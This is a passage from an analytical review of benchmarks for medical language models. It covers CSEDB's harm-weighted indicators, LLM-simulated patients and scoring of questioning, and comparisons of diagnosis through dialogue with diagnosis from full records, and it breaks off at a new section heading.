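Unlike ClinConsensus, which treats all criteria as equal, the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB) weights its criteria by how much harm a failure could do. Wang, Tang and colleagues, a different group from the makers of CMB, presented it in *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs illuminating safety and effectiveness* (npj Digital Medicine, December 2025). The benchmark has 2,069 open-ended questions across 26 hospital departments, and each question tests one of 30 indicators. Seven senior clinicians set the weights over three rounds of voting.

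| Weight | Safety indicators (17) | Effectiveness indicators (13) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Life-threatening symptoms; fatal diagnostic errors; absolutely contraindicated drugs; lethal drug interactions; omitting or stopping high-risk drugs; ignoring a severe allergy; missed suicide risk; high-risk drugs for children; wrong advice on poisoning | None |
| 4 | Errors in calculating doses; breaking standards for examinations and procedures | None |
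| 3 | Doses unsuited to organ function; misuse of antibiotics; made-up medical information; public health misinformation; misinformation about vaccine contraindications | Diagnosing common diseases; warning of rare or high-risk diseases; differential diagnosis; following guidelines; priorities when a patient has several diseases; spotting acute complications; warning of later complications; prevention and screening; justifying combined treatments |
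| 2 | None | Follow-up; choice of tests; lifestyle and adherence in chronic disease |
| 1 | Errors in clinical data | Interpreting reports |

An answer scores either 1 or 0 on some indicators and can earn partial credit on others. If three rules are worth 5, 4 and 3 points and an answer satisfies only the first, it scores 5/12, or 0.42. The overall score is the weighted average across all questions. A model that missed a lethal drug interaction (weight 5) but interpreted a report perfectly (weight 1) would average 17% on those two questions, compared with 50% without weights. Safety determines about two-thirds of the total.

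The weights solve a problem with the licensing exam, where a dangerous error loses as many marks as a mistake about health regulations. They are still one panel's judgment, and in 22 of the 26 departments a single specialist was responsible for both the questions and the standard for answering them.

### CSEDB's results

Wang, Tang and colleagues tested six models in May and June 2025. The models averaged 57.2% overall, 54.7% for safety and 62.3% for effectiveness. MedGPT, a Chinese medical model, came first with 91.2% for safety and 86.1% for effectiveness. Its reported lead over the second-best model was 15.3% overall and 19.8% for safety.

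The preprint, *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs* (2025), gives the score for every indicator. This is a selection, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Indicator | MedGPT | DeepSeek-R1 | OpenAI o3 | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal drug interactions | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.01 |
| Ignoring a severe allergy | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.11 |
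| Vaccine contraindications | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Diagnosing common diseases | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| Justifying combined treatments | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.10 |

MedGPT's advantage was mostly in safety. DeepSeek-R1 equalled it on differential diagnosis, and o3 beat it on vaccines.

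Claude's scores are hard to believe. They suggest it could diagnose only a tenth of common diseases, yet its predecessor, Claude 3.5, slightly outscored GPT-4o on CMB-Clin. A technical problem, such as answers being cut short, seems more likely than a lack of medical knowledge, but neither version of the paper discusses this. Without Claude, the averages would be roughly 64% for safety and 70% for effectiveness.

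The paper concludes that safety lags behind effectiveness in general-purpose models, and that all models do worse in high-risk scenarios, by an average of 13.3%. Both findings may partly reflect the scoring. According to the journal's list of indicators, 15 of the 17 safety indicators are all-or-nothing, compared with three of the 13 for effectiveness. All 11 indicators with weights of 4 or 5 are all-or-nothing too. An incomplete answer gets nothing on these questions but partial credit on most of the others. (Elsewhere, the paper counts only eight all-or-nothing safety indicators, so it isn't certain which rule applied.)

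A further experiment tests how much answers vary, which matters because a patient normally gets only one. Each model answered 60 questions ten times and was scored on its worst answer to each. MedGPT's score fell by about a third, DeepSeek-R1's fell to about 0.4, and Gemini's and Qwen's fell by two-thirds. A model with a good average can therefore still give a bad answer fairly often.

### MedGPT and the safeguards

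Medlinker, the company that built MedGPT, also helped build the benchmark. The preprint lists nine authors, including the first author, as Medlinker employees. The other authors are mostly hospital doctors, who declared no conflict of interest. Medlinker has since publicised the ranking in a press release, PR Newswire's *Chinese Medical AI Team's MedGPT Tops Global Rankings in New Clinical Benchmark* (2026).

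Wang, Tang and colleagues offer several checks on their results:

- **Other judges.** DeepSeek-R1, one of the models tested, also scored the answers. The researchers repeated the scoring with GPT-4.1, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.6. The first two gave the same ranking and the third nearly the same.
- **Agreement with doctors.** On 411 criteria in oncology, DeepSeek-R1's kappa with physicians was 0.42. The physicians' agreement with one another was 0.45, on a version of kappa for several raters.
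- **Translation.** On 210 questions translated into English, MedGPT still led by about 10%.
- **Another benchmark.** On part of HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark that also uses physicians' rubrics, MedGPT scored 0.902 and DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.893.

The first check makes it unlikely that the ranking resulted from DeepSeek-R1's biases as a judge. However, scores differed between judges by an average of 0.23 to 0.25. The paper calls this difference small, but if it is on the same scale from 0 to 1, it is larger than MedGPT's lead. The second check shows that the judge is about as reliable as a doctor, and that doctors agree only moderately on these criteria.

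None of the first three checks addresses the main concern, which is that people who know what a product does well may write a test that suits it, even unintentionally. Medlinker designed MedGPT around particular safety requirements, and its employees helped choose the safety indicators. The last check is the most relevant because outsiders wrote the questions, and the lead shrinks to about 0.01 on it. The paper treats this as confirmation because the models rank in the same order. Both scored near the top of the scale, which leaves little room for a gap, but the result doesn't independently support a large lead.

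Differences in instructions may explain part of the gap. When the researchers gave DeepSeek-R1 a detailed prompt for structuring its medical answers, its safety score rose significantly, including on 60 questions they had set aside while writing the prompt. A finished medical product may have similar instructions built in, but the general models in the main comparison received only the question. The comparison would be fairer if every model received the same prompt.

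### Noticing a fact and asking for it

The written cases test whether a model uses the information it is given, but not whether it asks for what is missing. Before the questions were final, three specialists in medical data checked that each case contained everything needed for its intended test, so in cases for the severe allergy indicator, the allergy is somewhere in the text. A model passes if it notices the allergy and avoids the drug, a useful skill that some models lacked. A model could score 100% on this indicator without ever asking about allergies, but in a clinic, the patient may not mention an allergy until someone asks.

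ClinConsensus comes a little closer, because some of its criteria reward a model for pointing out missing information, such as the vital signs of the man with chest pain. But the model only has to name what is missing and never receives it. Some cases include earlier conversation, but the judge scores only the final reply. Researchers can apply rubrics to whole dialogues if a person or program plays the patient.

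Wang, Tang and colleagues list CSEDB's single-turn format as a limitation, although the press release describes the benchmark as a departure from "traditional static question-and-answer formats". A model's safety score covers the risks of handling known facts badly, but none of the 2,069 questions tests the risk that the model never obtains those facts.

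## Simulated patients and the scoring of a model's questions

To test whether a model would ask about an allergy, researchers need someone to play a patient who has one. It is impractical for people to do this in thousands of consultations each time a developer changes a model, so researchers use a language model as the patient. This simulated patient should answer each question without making anything up or revealing parts of its case file that it wasn't asked about.

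### Giving a language model the case file

In *An Automatic Evaluation Framework for Multi-turn Medical Consultations Capabilities*, Liao, Meng and colleagues (2023) turned 2,909 multiple-choice questions for American medical licensing exams into simulated patients. They split each question into the facts of the case and a task, such as choosing the most likely diagnosis. ChatGPT wrote an opening request from the facts and then played the patient. In its prompt, the researchers gave it all the facts and told it to talk colloquially and give one piece of information per reply, in fewer than 15 words.

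Liao and colleagues limited each reply because they had found that a patient model given the whole file revealed facts the doctor model hadn't asked about. They also wanted the patient to be honest, meaning it shouldn't report symptoms missing from the file, although their published prompt has no instruction about this.

The example patient is a 61-year-old man with chest pain. The pain gets worse after large meals and better with an antacid, which suggests acid reflux, but his father died of a heart attack and he is worried about his own heart. He opens by asking what is causing his chest pain after eating, which reveals the most useful clue before the doctor model has asked anything.

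When each doctor model stopped asking questions, ChatGPT answered the original exam question from the conversation. Because ChatGPT always gave the answer, differences in the results came from the conversations. On the largest set with a public source, 1,127 questions from MedQA, ChatGPT got 35.5% right from the opening request alone and 53.5% from the full facts. With conversations from the best doctor model, a version of the open model Vicuna trained on consultations, it got 40.2% right, which closed only about a quarter of the gap.

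### A rule for each kind of question

The same group's next patient follows a fixed procedure instead of a single prompt. Liao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator*, describe four steps, all carried out by language models:

1. Sort the doctor model's latest turn into one of five groups: inquiry, advice, demand, other topic or conclusion.
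2. If it is an inquiry or advice, decide whether it is specific or too vague.
3. If it is specific, search the case file and copy out any passage that answers it.
4. Write a reply from that passage, the conversation so far and a rule for this class of turn.

| Doctor model's turn | Rule for the reply |
|---|---|
| Effective inquiry: the file has the answer | Give that fact |
| Ineffective inquiry: the file has no answer | Say no, or express uncertainty |
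| Ambiguous inquiry: too broad | Ask for a more specific question |
| Effective advice: the file has the result of the suggested test or treatment | Give the result |
| Ineffective advice: the file has no result | Accept the advice |
| Ambiguous advice: too broad | Ask for more specific advice |
| Demand: a physical action, such as lying on one side | Point out that the consultation is online |
| Other topic | Return to the medical problem |

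The ten classes include an opening turn, which the patient answers with the main complaint, and a conclusion, which needs no reply.

The third step is the main protection against leaks because the model that writes the reply sees only the matching passage and can reveal little else. Liao and colleagues had noticed that doctor models could get more information by repeatedly asking vague questions, and the rule for such questions prevents this.

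The exchange below is an invented example. The patient is the woman with a fever and cough. Her file includes the facts that her father has been coughing for months and that her X-ray shows a cavity high in one lung. It has no information about her weight.

| Turn | What the doctor model does | Class | Passage retrieved | What the patient replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks her to describe her health in general | Ambiguous inquiry | None | She asks what the doctor wants to know |
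| 2 | Asks whether anyone at home is ill | Effective inquiry | Father's cough | Her father has been coughing for months |
| 3 | Asks whether she has lost weight | Ineffective inquiry | None | No |
| 4 | Recommends a chest X-ray | Effective advice | X-ray result | She has had one, and it showed a cavity |

The third reply is a problem because weight loss is a common sign of tuberculosis, and the file doesn't say whether she has lost any. The rule lets the simulator either express uncertainty or say no, and saying no turns a gap in the record into a medical finding. This happens in the paper's sample conversation, about a lump on the outer ear that keeps bleeding and won't heal. The doctor model asks whether the lump has grown or hardened. The simulator classes this as an ineffective inquiry, and the patient replies that there has been no noticeable change, which a doctor trying to rule out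 cancer would take seriously.

### Testing the simulated patient

To test the simulator, Liao and colleagues took 50 real hospital cases and had GPT-4 write ten rounds of dialogue for each. Human reviewers corrected the answers and the class of each question. This produced 4,000 test questions, or eight per round, presumably one for each class in the table of rules. People also played the patient, and six measures compared their replies with those of the simulators:

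- accuracy, or how much of the right passage the reply contains
- passiveness, or how little it adds from the rest of the file
- caution, or how little it leaks when the file has no answer
- honesty, or whether it denies having information that isn't in the file
- guidance, or whether it asks a vague doctor to be specific
- focus, or whether it brings the doctor back to the consultation

The new simulator came closer to the human players than the other simulators did, and it did better than plain GPT-4 on every measure. Its behaviour was steadier than people's as conversations got longer, but it was slightly worse than people at classifying the doctor's turns.

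These measures are crude because the first three count overlapping words and the other three look for words from a list. A patient who answered a question about weight with "no, but I've been coughing up blood" would count as honest because the reply contains "no". The comparison also tests how well the simulator's rules are followed, so it shows that the simulator can keep to a file roughly as well as a person can, but not that real patients behave this way.

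A simulated patient that follows its instructions can still reveal the answer if its file contains it. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that the diagnosis appears directly in the records of their second set of 50 hospital cases, which they used to test doctor models. GPT-4 picked the right diagnosis from five options in 64% of these cases, compared with 53% of 150 exam cases that required more reasoning.

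Later simulators have stricter controls. *MedClarify* (2026) limits its patient to one piece of information per question and forbids it to name a disease. *MedDialogRubrics* (Gong, Fang and colleagues, 2026) breaks each file into single facts and checks the patient's replies against them. If a reply conflicts with the file, the system blocks it, adds a warning to the prompt and has the patient answer again.

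With a basic prompt, the simulated patient had a hallucination rate of 12.9%. Restricting it to the listed facts lowered the rate to 7.6%, and the correction step lowered it to 4.9%. The paper lists "hallucination-free patient simulation" among its contributions, which is an exaggeration. If 4.9% is the share of replies with an error, and errors are independent, about 45% of 12-turn consultations would contain at least one error.

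### Counting the facts a model finds

Researchers can also use the file to score the doctor model's questions, because it lists what the model could have found out. In the 2024 hospital cases, GPT-4 uncovered more of the file than any other model, but still only 39%. About nine in ten of its questions were specific, but fewer than one in four drew out information from the file. The second figure understates the quality of the questions a little, because asking a feverish patient about recent travel is sensible even if her record doesn't mention travel.

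Three later benchmarks examine models' questions in more detail. *The Dialogue That Heals* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents MAQuE. *MedKGEval* (Yu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated patients from a database of medical facts, and MedDialogRubrics scores models against a list of questions they should ask. Chinese teams made all three, but only MedKGEval is explicitly designed to test models in Chinese.

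| | MAQuE | MedKGEval | MedDialogRubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 3,000 claimed, 2,824 listed | 1,000 in each language, half about diagnosis and half about medication | 5,200 in the abstract, over 4,700 in the experiments |
| Origin of the cases | Mostly US exam questions and medical journals | Databases linking diseases, symptoms and drugs | Synthetic, from medical reference works |
| Language | Mostly English-language sources | Chinese and English | Not stated |
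| Simulated patient | GPT-4o-mini | QwQ-32B, directed by DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 |
| Doctor models | 11 | 8 | 4 |
| Main score for questioning | Share of the file's facts uncovered | Mark from 0 to 2 for history-taking | Weighted share of essential questions asked |

MAQuE divides each file into an average of about 24 facts, such as "lips sometimes painful" or "has tried vaseline". The simulated patient selects up to three relevant facts for each reply, and the doctor model can ask questions for at most ten rounds. GPT-5 then makes the diagnosis from the conversation. As in the 2023 study, using one model for all the diagnoses separates skill at questioning from skill at diagnosis.

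The ten scores cover diagnostic accuracy, its stability across specialties, the share of facts found, the relevance of the questions, how well the model stays in the doctor's role, coherence, the number of questions, the amount of text generated, clarity and empathy. The table shows four of these scores for a selection of models.

| Source of the information | Correct diagnoses (%) | Facts found (%) | Questions asked | Empathy (0 to 1) |
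|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main complaint only | 40.4 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 69.2 | 37.4 | 9.6 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5-Chat | 68.4 | 30.2 | 8.7 | 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67.2 | 28.8 | 6.7 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.2 | 38.5 | 9.7 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 32.2 | 9.9 | 0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 55.5 | 22.6 | 5.1 | 0.54 |
| UltraMedical | 54.0 | 22.5 | 10.0 | 0.88 |
| HuatuoGPT-o1-7B | 46.4 | 18.7 | 8.1 | 0.64 |
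| Full file | 85.2 | – | – | – |

All these models are out of date, but some patterns are still interesting. DeepSeek-V3 did worse than the far smaller Qwen3-8B, probably because it asked half as many questions. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model, did barely better after questioning the patient than it did with the main complaint alone. UltraMedical, also a medical model, had the highest score for empathy and one of the lowest for diagnosis.

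No model uncovered even 40% of the facts, which Gong and colleagues find worrying. But all facts count equally in the score, and many hardly matter to the diagnosis. Gemini asked three fewer questions than Claude and found fewer facts, yet its conversations led to slightly more correct diagnoses. Finding every fact would often have been impossible, because ten replies with three facts each make 30, and the cases from MedQA, the largest group, average 36.

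The test also makes questioning easier than it is in a clinic, where a doctor has to think of the possible diagnoses first. The published prompt for the doctor model lists these diagnoses, so the model can choose questions that distinguish between them.

### Scoring against the questions a doctor should ask

MedDialogRubrics deals with the problem of unimportant facts by listing, for each case, the questions a competent doctor would ask. A language model drafts each list from medical guidelines, and a second model scores the drafts and sends weak ones back for revision. Three experts then vote on each item and keep it if at least two approve. The lists contain more than 60,000 items, roughly 12 per case, and cover symptom details, warning signs, other possible diagnoses, medical history, social circumstances and the effect on daily life.

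Each item has a weight for its importance, and a panel of LLM judges decides whether the doctor model asked about it. Suppose the list for the woman with a fever assigned 3 points to ill relatives, 3 to coughing up blood, 2 to drug allergies and 1 to her job. A model that asked only about relatives and allergies would score 5 out of 9, or 56%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with about 52%, which it reached after nine or ten turns. DeepSeek-R1 levelled off near 40%, and Qwen3-235B hardly got past 30% to 35%. GPT-5 was below 30% at the fourth turn, but it had overtaken DeepSeek-R1 by the ninth and was still improving at the end. A shorter limit on the consultation could have put DeepSeek-R1 ahead of GPT-5.

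Gong and colleagues conclude that even advanced models miss nearly half of the essential points. This follows if the score is the share of the list that a model covered, as in their formula. However, in the caption to their graph they call the score "precision", which normally means the share of the model's questions that matched something on the list. By that definition, 52% would mean that about half of Gemini's questions were on the list, and we couldn't infer from it how many essential questions Gemini missed.

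Like the vocational college's marking sheet, though, a list of essential questions can reward a memorised checklist.

### Scoring each turn

MedKGEval scores the doctor model during the conversation. Its cases come from a knowledge graph, a database that links each disease to its symptoms and each drug to its uses, risks and interactions. Three other language models run the test as director, patient and judge. The director picks medically consistent facts from the graph and decides what the patient should bring up next. The patient puts these facts into everyday language, and the judge marks each of the doctor model's replies.

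In the medication cases, the patient asks most of the questions. For example, a patient might ask whether a drug is suitable for a certain condition and then mention having high blood pressure. This tests whether the model warns against taking the drug. DeepSeek-R1 did best in Chinese, with 0.89 out of 1 for correctness and 0.76 for completeness. All eight models scored higher for correctness than for completeness in both languages.

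In the diagnosis cases, the doctor model gets up to 3 points for the diagnosis and up to 2 for history-taking. Yu and colleagues convert both scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Diagnosis, Chinese | History-taking, Chinese | Diagnosis, English | History-taking, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
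| Qwen3-235B | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Citrus | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| HuatuoGPT | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Lingshu | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| MedGemma | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The judge gives partial credit for a related or similar disease, so DeepSeek-R1's diagnosis score of 0.49 doesn't mean that it was right in 49% of cases. The model scored lower for history-taking in English than in Chinese because it gave a diagnosis after an average of 1.1 turns in English, compared with 2.8 in Chinese. Even 2.8 turns is very short for a medical history, so its history-taking score of 0.69 in Chinese seems generous.

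The simulated patient volunteers one or two symptoms in each round, whether or not the doctor model asks about them, so a model can learn the symptoms despite poor questioning. This may be why Qwen3 had the second-lowest score for history-taking in English but the second-highest for diagnosis.

Yu and colleagues chose QwQ-32B to play the patient partly because its responses varied least between doctor models. Consistency makes the comparison fairer, but a simulated patient should give different answers to different questions, and one that ignored the doctor completely would get the best score on this measure.

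In one experiment, they removed the director. In the diagnosis cases, the share of patient messages that matched the knowledge graph fell from 95% to 60%. DeepSeek-R1's diagnosis score in Chinese fell from 0.49 to 0.38, and its history-taking score fell from 0.69 to 0.33. Only the simulated patient had changed, but the drop in history-taking score would have moved DeepSeek-R1 from first place to sixth if the other models' scores had stayed the same. History-taking scores from benchmarks with different simulated patients are therefore not comparable.

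### Whether the judge can recognise good questioning

Shi, Xu and colleagues (2023) based *LLM-Mini-CEX* on a form that senior doctors use to assess junior ones during real consultations. They removed the parts about physical examination and ended up with 26 items on interviewing, humane treatment of the patient, diagnosis and treatment, and overall competence. To simulate the patient, they trained BLOOM, an open language model, on 120,000 medical dialogues. Many of the team are at the Shanghai laboratory that runs MedBench.

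Experts and ChatGPT marked the same 500 test dialogues. ChatGPT agreed well with the experts on most items about humane treatment, but Shi and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that it can replace experts there. On patience, for instance, ChatGPT was 99.4% accurate, but the published figures imply that the experts gave this point to every dialogue, so a judge that always awarded it would have scored 100%.

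On five of the seven items about diagnosis and treatment, ChatGPT agreed with the experts less than half the time. It marked emergencies less well than its 87% accuracy suggests. Judging from the figures, it credited the doctor model with handling an emergency properly in 72 dialogues, while the experts did so in seven.

Newer judges are better, but researchers have rarely checked the judgments that matter most. The MAQuE team compared its judge's scores on 208 conversations with those of seven people who had no medical training. The correlation was 0.99 for empathy, 0.92 for staying in role, 0.85 for coherence and 0.66 for clarity. The team didn't check the judge's scores for facts found or relevance. The published prompt for relevance is identical to the one for facts found, so it isn't clear what the relevance score measures.

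MedDialogRubrics used a majority vote of three judges, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, which agreed with experts fairly well, with an F1 of 75% to 79%. Two of those judges were also among the four models that played the doctor.

People's preferences aren't a perfect standard either. Liao and colleagues asked medical students and laypeople to choose between pairs of consultations. Of the automatic measures, variety of wording correlated most with their choices, and diagnostic accuracy correlated least. A model with varied wording can apparently win such a comparison even when its diagnosis is wrong.

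### Patients who ramble, withhold or invent

Simulated patients are often much easier to interview than real ones. In the conversation about the ear lump, the doctor model recommends a scan, and the patient recites MRI findings, including soft tissue thickening in the "cartilaginous segment" of the ear canal. Most simulated patients also answer every question immediately and as truthfully as they can from the information in their files.

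A cooperative simulated patient can still be useful because every doctor model faces the same one, and a model that doesn't ask this patient about allergies is unlikely to do better with a reluctant one. But a high score shows only what the model can do under good conditions, and harder patients might change the ranking.

MAQuE tested this by making its simulated patients gradually more difficult. GPT-4o-mini, acting as both interviewer and diagnostician, diagnosed 57.6% of cases correctly with a basic patient. Limiting each reply to three facts lowered this to 56.8%, vague or colloquial language to 52.0%, and faulty memory and strong emotions to 51.4%. The share of facts the model found fell from 51% to 40%. Its empathy score rose from 0.43 to 0.72 when the patients became emotional, so calm patients may give a model little opportunity to show empathy.

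In *MedDialBench*, Luo, Jiang and Wu (2026) ran a more controlled experiment with 85 cases and five recent models. They varied five aspects of the patient's behaviour, each at two levels of severity, and also tried six combinations. With the cooperative version, this made 17 versions of each patient and 7,225 dialogues. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses for some of the more severe versions.

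| Model | Cooperative | Incoherent | Withholds facts | Invents symptoms | Withholds and invents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6 | 92.9 | 76.5 | 60.0 | 52.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4 | 81.2 | 74.1 | 63.5 | 47.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6 | 82.4 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 29.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1 | 72.9 | 62.4 | 54.1 | 38.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4 | 76.5 | 63.5 | 49.4 | 32.9 |
| Average | 78.8 | 81.2 | 68.9 | 56.5 | 40.2 |

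The scores with cooperative patients are somewhat inflated because Luo and colleagues kept only cases that at least one of the five models had diagnosed correctly.

Incoherent patients did no harm on average, which suggests that simulated patients' unrealistic fluency matters less than one might expect. But these patients rambled and therefore revealed slightly more than the cooperative ones. MAQuE's patients with unusual ways of speaking gave only one or two short sentences, and they did lower accuracy. Patients who express themselves badly and say little are probably the harder test. The doctor models also differed, since GPT-4o-mini is much older and weaker than the five in MedDialBench.

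Withholding information is the most realistic of the difficult behaviours. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60% to 81% of patients said they had kept medically relevant information from a clinician. The patient in their example reveals a hidden fact only after the doctor model asks directly, explains why it matters and offers reassurance, a skill that cooperative patients don't require. When patients withheld information, accuracy fell by about ten points on average, though the fall was statistically significant for only two of the five models.

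Invented symptoms lowered scores more, and the drop was significant for every model. Gemini also lost its lead and fell behind GPT-5.4, though by only three cases. This result is less relevant to ordinary consultations because, although patients do exaggerate and sometimes lie, the invented symptoms in some of these scripts point neatly towards a different disease.

A difficult patient is a fair test only if the simulator behaves as instructed. Luo and colleagues tried four models in the role and listed nine things the patient should do in a trial case. Claude Opus 4.5 did all nine, while GPT-5.1 did two and otherwise behaved like a slightly reserved, cooperative patient. They chose Claude, and another model checked 100 of the dialogues and found the intended behaviour in 94% of those that called for it. Smaller models did badly in the same role, which raises the question of whether MAQuE's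 difficult patients, which all depend on GPT-4o-mini, behave as instructed.

Real patients may also have aims of their own, and *TeleMedBench* (2026) lists newer benchmarks that give patients hidden tasks or concerns.

Luo and colleagues conclude that better questioning can recover facts that a patient withholds but can't make up for facts that a patient invents. One of their cases suggests an exception. The patient had a dangerous reaction to the antipsychotic drug haloperidol, but reported a headache and stiff neck that he didn't have, symptoms that suggest meningitis. Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked what medication he was taking and got the diagnosis wrong. Claude Opus 4.6 asked, learned that he was taking haloperidol and diagnosed him correctly.

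## The same cases given whole and through dialogue

A model that misdiagnoses a simulated patient might have got the case wrong even with the complete record. To find out whether the dialogue caused the error, researchers have to test the model on the same case both ways. Models from 2023 and 2024 did much worse through dialogue, though only part of the drop came from poor questioning. In October 2026, Microsoft published much better results for a newer system in an interactive test.

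### AI Hospital

Fan, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Hospital*, made this comparison with Chinese medical records. They collected the records from a medical website and kept 506 after physicians reviewed them and incomplete ones were discarded. Most come from surgery, internal medicine, and obstetrics and gynaecology. Doctors checked a sample and judged 94% of it fundamentally correct, so a few of the reference diagnoses may be wrong.

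Language models play all four roles in a consultation:

| Role | Model | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | GPT-3.5 | Symptoms, past illnesses and habits |
| Examiner | GPT-3.5 | Test results |
| Doctor | The model under test | Nothing at the start |
| Chief physician | GPT-4 | The whole record, including the diagnosis and treatment |

The patient opens with the main complaint. The doctor model then asks questions and requests tests. The examiner rejects vague requests, and if the record has no result for a test, it reports that test as normal. Once the doctor model reaches a diagnosis or runs out of turns, it writes a five-part report. The chief physician compares each part with the record and marks it from 1 to 4, and Fan and colleagues convert the marks to a scale from 0 to 100.

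For comparison, GPT-4 also wrote a report directly from the patient's complete history and test results. The middle column below shows the results when three doctor models interviewed the same patient separately and then discussed the case.

| Part of the report | GPT-4 in dialogue | Three models together | GPT-4 with the full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 69.0 | 80.3 | Given |
| Examinations | 25.1 | 49.6 | Given |
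| Diagnosis | 29.4 | 39.6 | 58.9 |
| Reasons for the diagnosis | 30.8 | 44.2 | 66.6 |
| Treatment plan | 26.9 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

GPT-4's scores roughly halved in dialogue, and the other models did worse still on diagnosis. Even with the full record, GPT-4 fell 41 points short of full marks for diagnosis, and it scored another 30 points lower in dialogue.

A second measure compares the diseases GPT-4 named with those in the record. In dialogue, it found only 22% of the diseases in the record, compared with 39% when it was given the full record. Of the diseases it named, 50% were right, not much lower than the 59% it got with the full record.

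The biggest weakness was ordering tests. In a sample of 50 consultations, GPT-4 had 378 exchanges with patients but only 61 with the examiner, or little more than one per patient. Fan and colleagues reviewed 219 cases in which GPT-4's diagnosis got the lowest mark. In 99 of them, it had not requested a necessary test. For example, it missed one patient's gallstones because it never recommended an abdominal ultrasound. In another 52, it concentrated on one problem, such as a swollen foot, and missed a related illness, such as diabetes. In the remaining 68, it had the information and still reached the wrong conclusion, so it would probably also have failed if given the whole case at once.

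A model given the full record can see which tests the real doctor chose, and that choice is itself a clue. For example, the record contains an ultrasound result only because the doctor thought an ultrasound was worth ordering. In dialogue, the model has to choose the tests itself, and if it orders a reasonable test that the doctor didn't, the examiner reports a normal result.

### Four possible causes

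At least four things can lower a model's score when it gets a case through dialogue instead of as a complete written case, and isolating each one requires a different experiment.

| Possible cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| The model never obtained the facts | Full case against a written summary of what the model learned |
| It obtained the facts but didn't put them together | The same facts as a dialogue and as a paragraph |
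| The simulated patient held something back | The same case and doctor model with a different patient |
| The test took away the answer options | The same facts with and without options |

AI Hospital rules out the last cause because GPT-4 had no answer options in either condition. It can't fully separate the other three causes. The three models together scored higher on symptoms and tests than GPT-4 alone and closed about a third of the gap in diagnosis. This suggests that missing facts mattered, but the discussion may also have improved the models' reasoning.

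Two other experiments separate the causes better. Both tested models from 2023 and 2024 on English-language cases, mostly from American licensing exams, so their exact scores are weak evidence about Chinese consultations or current models.

### Missing facts and scattered facts

Johri, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, a paper in *Nature Medicine*, describe a test called CRAFT-MD. It has 2,000 cases, and the model receives each one in four forms:

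- the original vignette
- a dialogue, in which the model questions a simulated patient until it is confident of the diagnosis
- the patient's opening statement alone
- a summary, which rewrites the dialogue as a single paragraph and includes only what the patient revealed

The model then chooses from four diagnoses or names one without options. The table gives the percentage of correct diagnoses, first with options and then without.

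| Model | Vignette | Summary | Dialogue | Opening statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 82.0 / 48.6 | 66.9 / 27.2 | 62.7 / 26.4 | 52.0 / 13.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.7 / 37.5 | 50.7 / 17.4 | 46.7 / 16.9 | 43.5 / 12.3 |
| Mistral 7B (v2) | 63.7 / 22.2 | 51.3 / 5.6 | 42.6 / 6.6 | 44.8 / 5.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | 39.5 / 16.9 | 33.5 / 8.1 | 31.9 / 6.6 | 30.4 / 6.5 |

The summary is the most useful of the four forms. It contains the same facts as the dialogue, so the difference between the summary and dialogue scores shows how much a model's score drops when the facts are spread over many turns. The summary and the vignette are both paragraphs, so the difference between their scores comes mainly from facts that the model did not obtain in the dialogue.

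With answer options, GPT-4 scored 19.3 points lower in the dialogue than on the vignette. Missing facts account for about 15 of those points, and facts scattered across turns for about four. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 show a similar split. Scattered facts affected Mistral more, accounting for almost nine of the 21 points it lost, and it did slightly better with the opening statement alone than after questioning the patient. Johri and colleagues emphasise that models struggle to combine information from several turns. The results with summaries support this, but by this calculation missing facts matter more.

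Some of those facts may be missing for reasons other than poor questioning. CRAFT-MD has no examiner, and some vignettes include findings that a patient could hardly report. In one, a man in intensive care has blisters that survive a light touch but break under firmer pressure. The vignette also uses the term "vesicular rash", while the simulated patient says he has a rash with blisters. In the dialogue, the model therefore has to translate the complaint into medical language itself, which a doctor has already done in the vignette.

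*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the CRAFT-MD comparison with questions from neurosurgery board exams. Accuracy again fell when cases were presented through conversation, but it improved when the system provided structured access to clinical data. This fits the explanation that a patient couldn't supply some of the lost facts.

Contamination could also produce a gap, because a model that had memorised an exam question would recognise the vignette but not the dialogue. It's unlikely to be the main cause here, because models also did better with vignettes than with dialogue on 100 new skin disease cases that Johri and colleagues wrote, which no model could have seen before.

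### Deciding whether to ask

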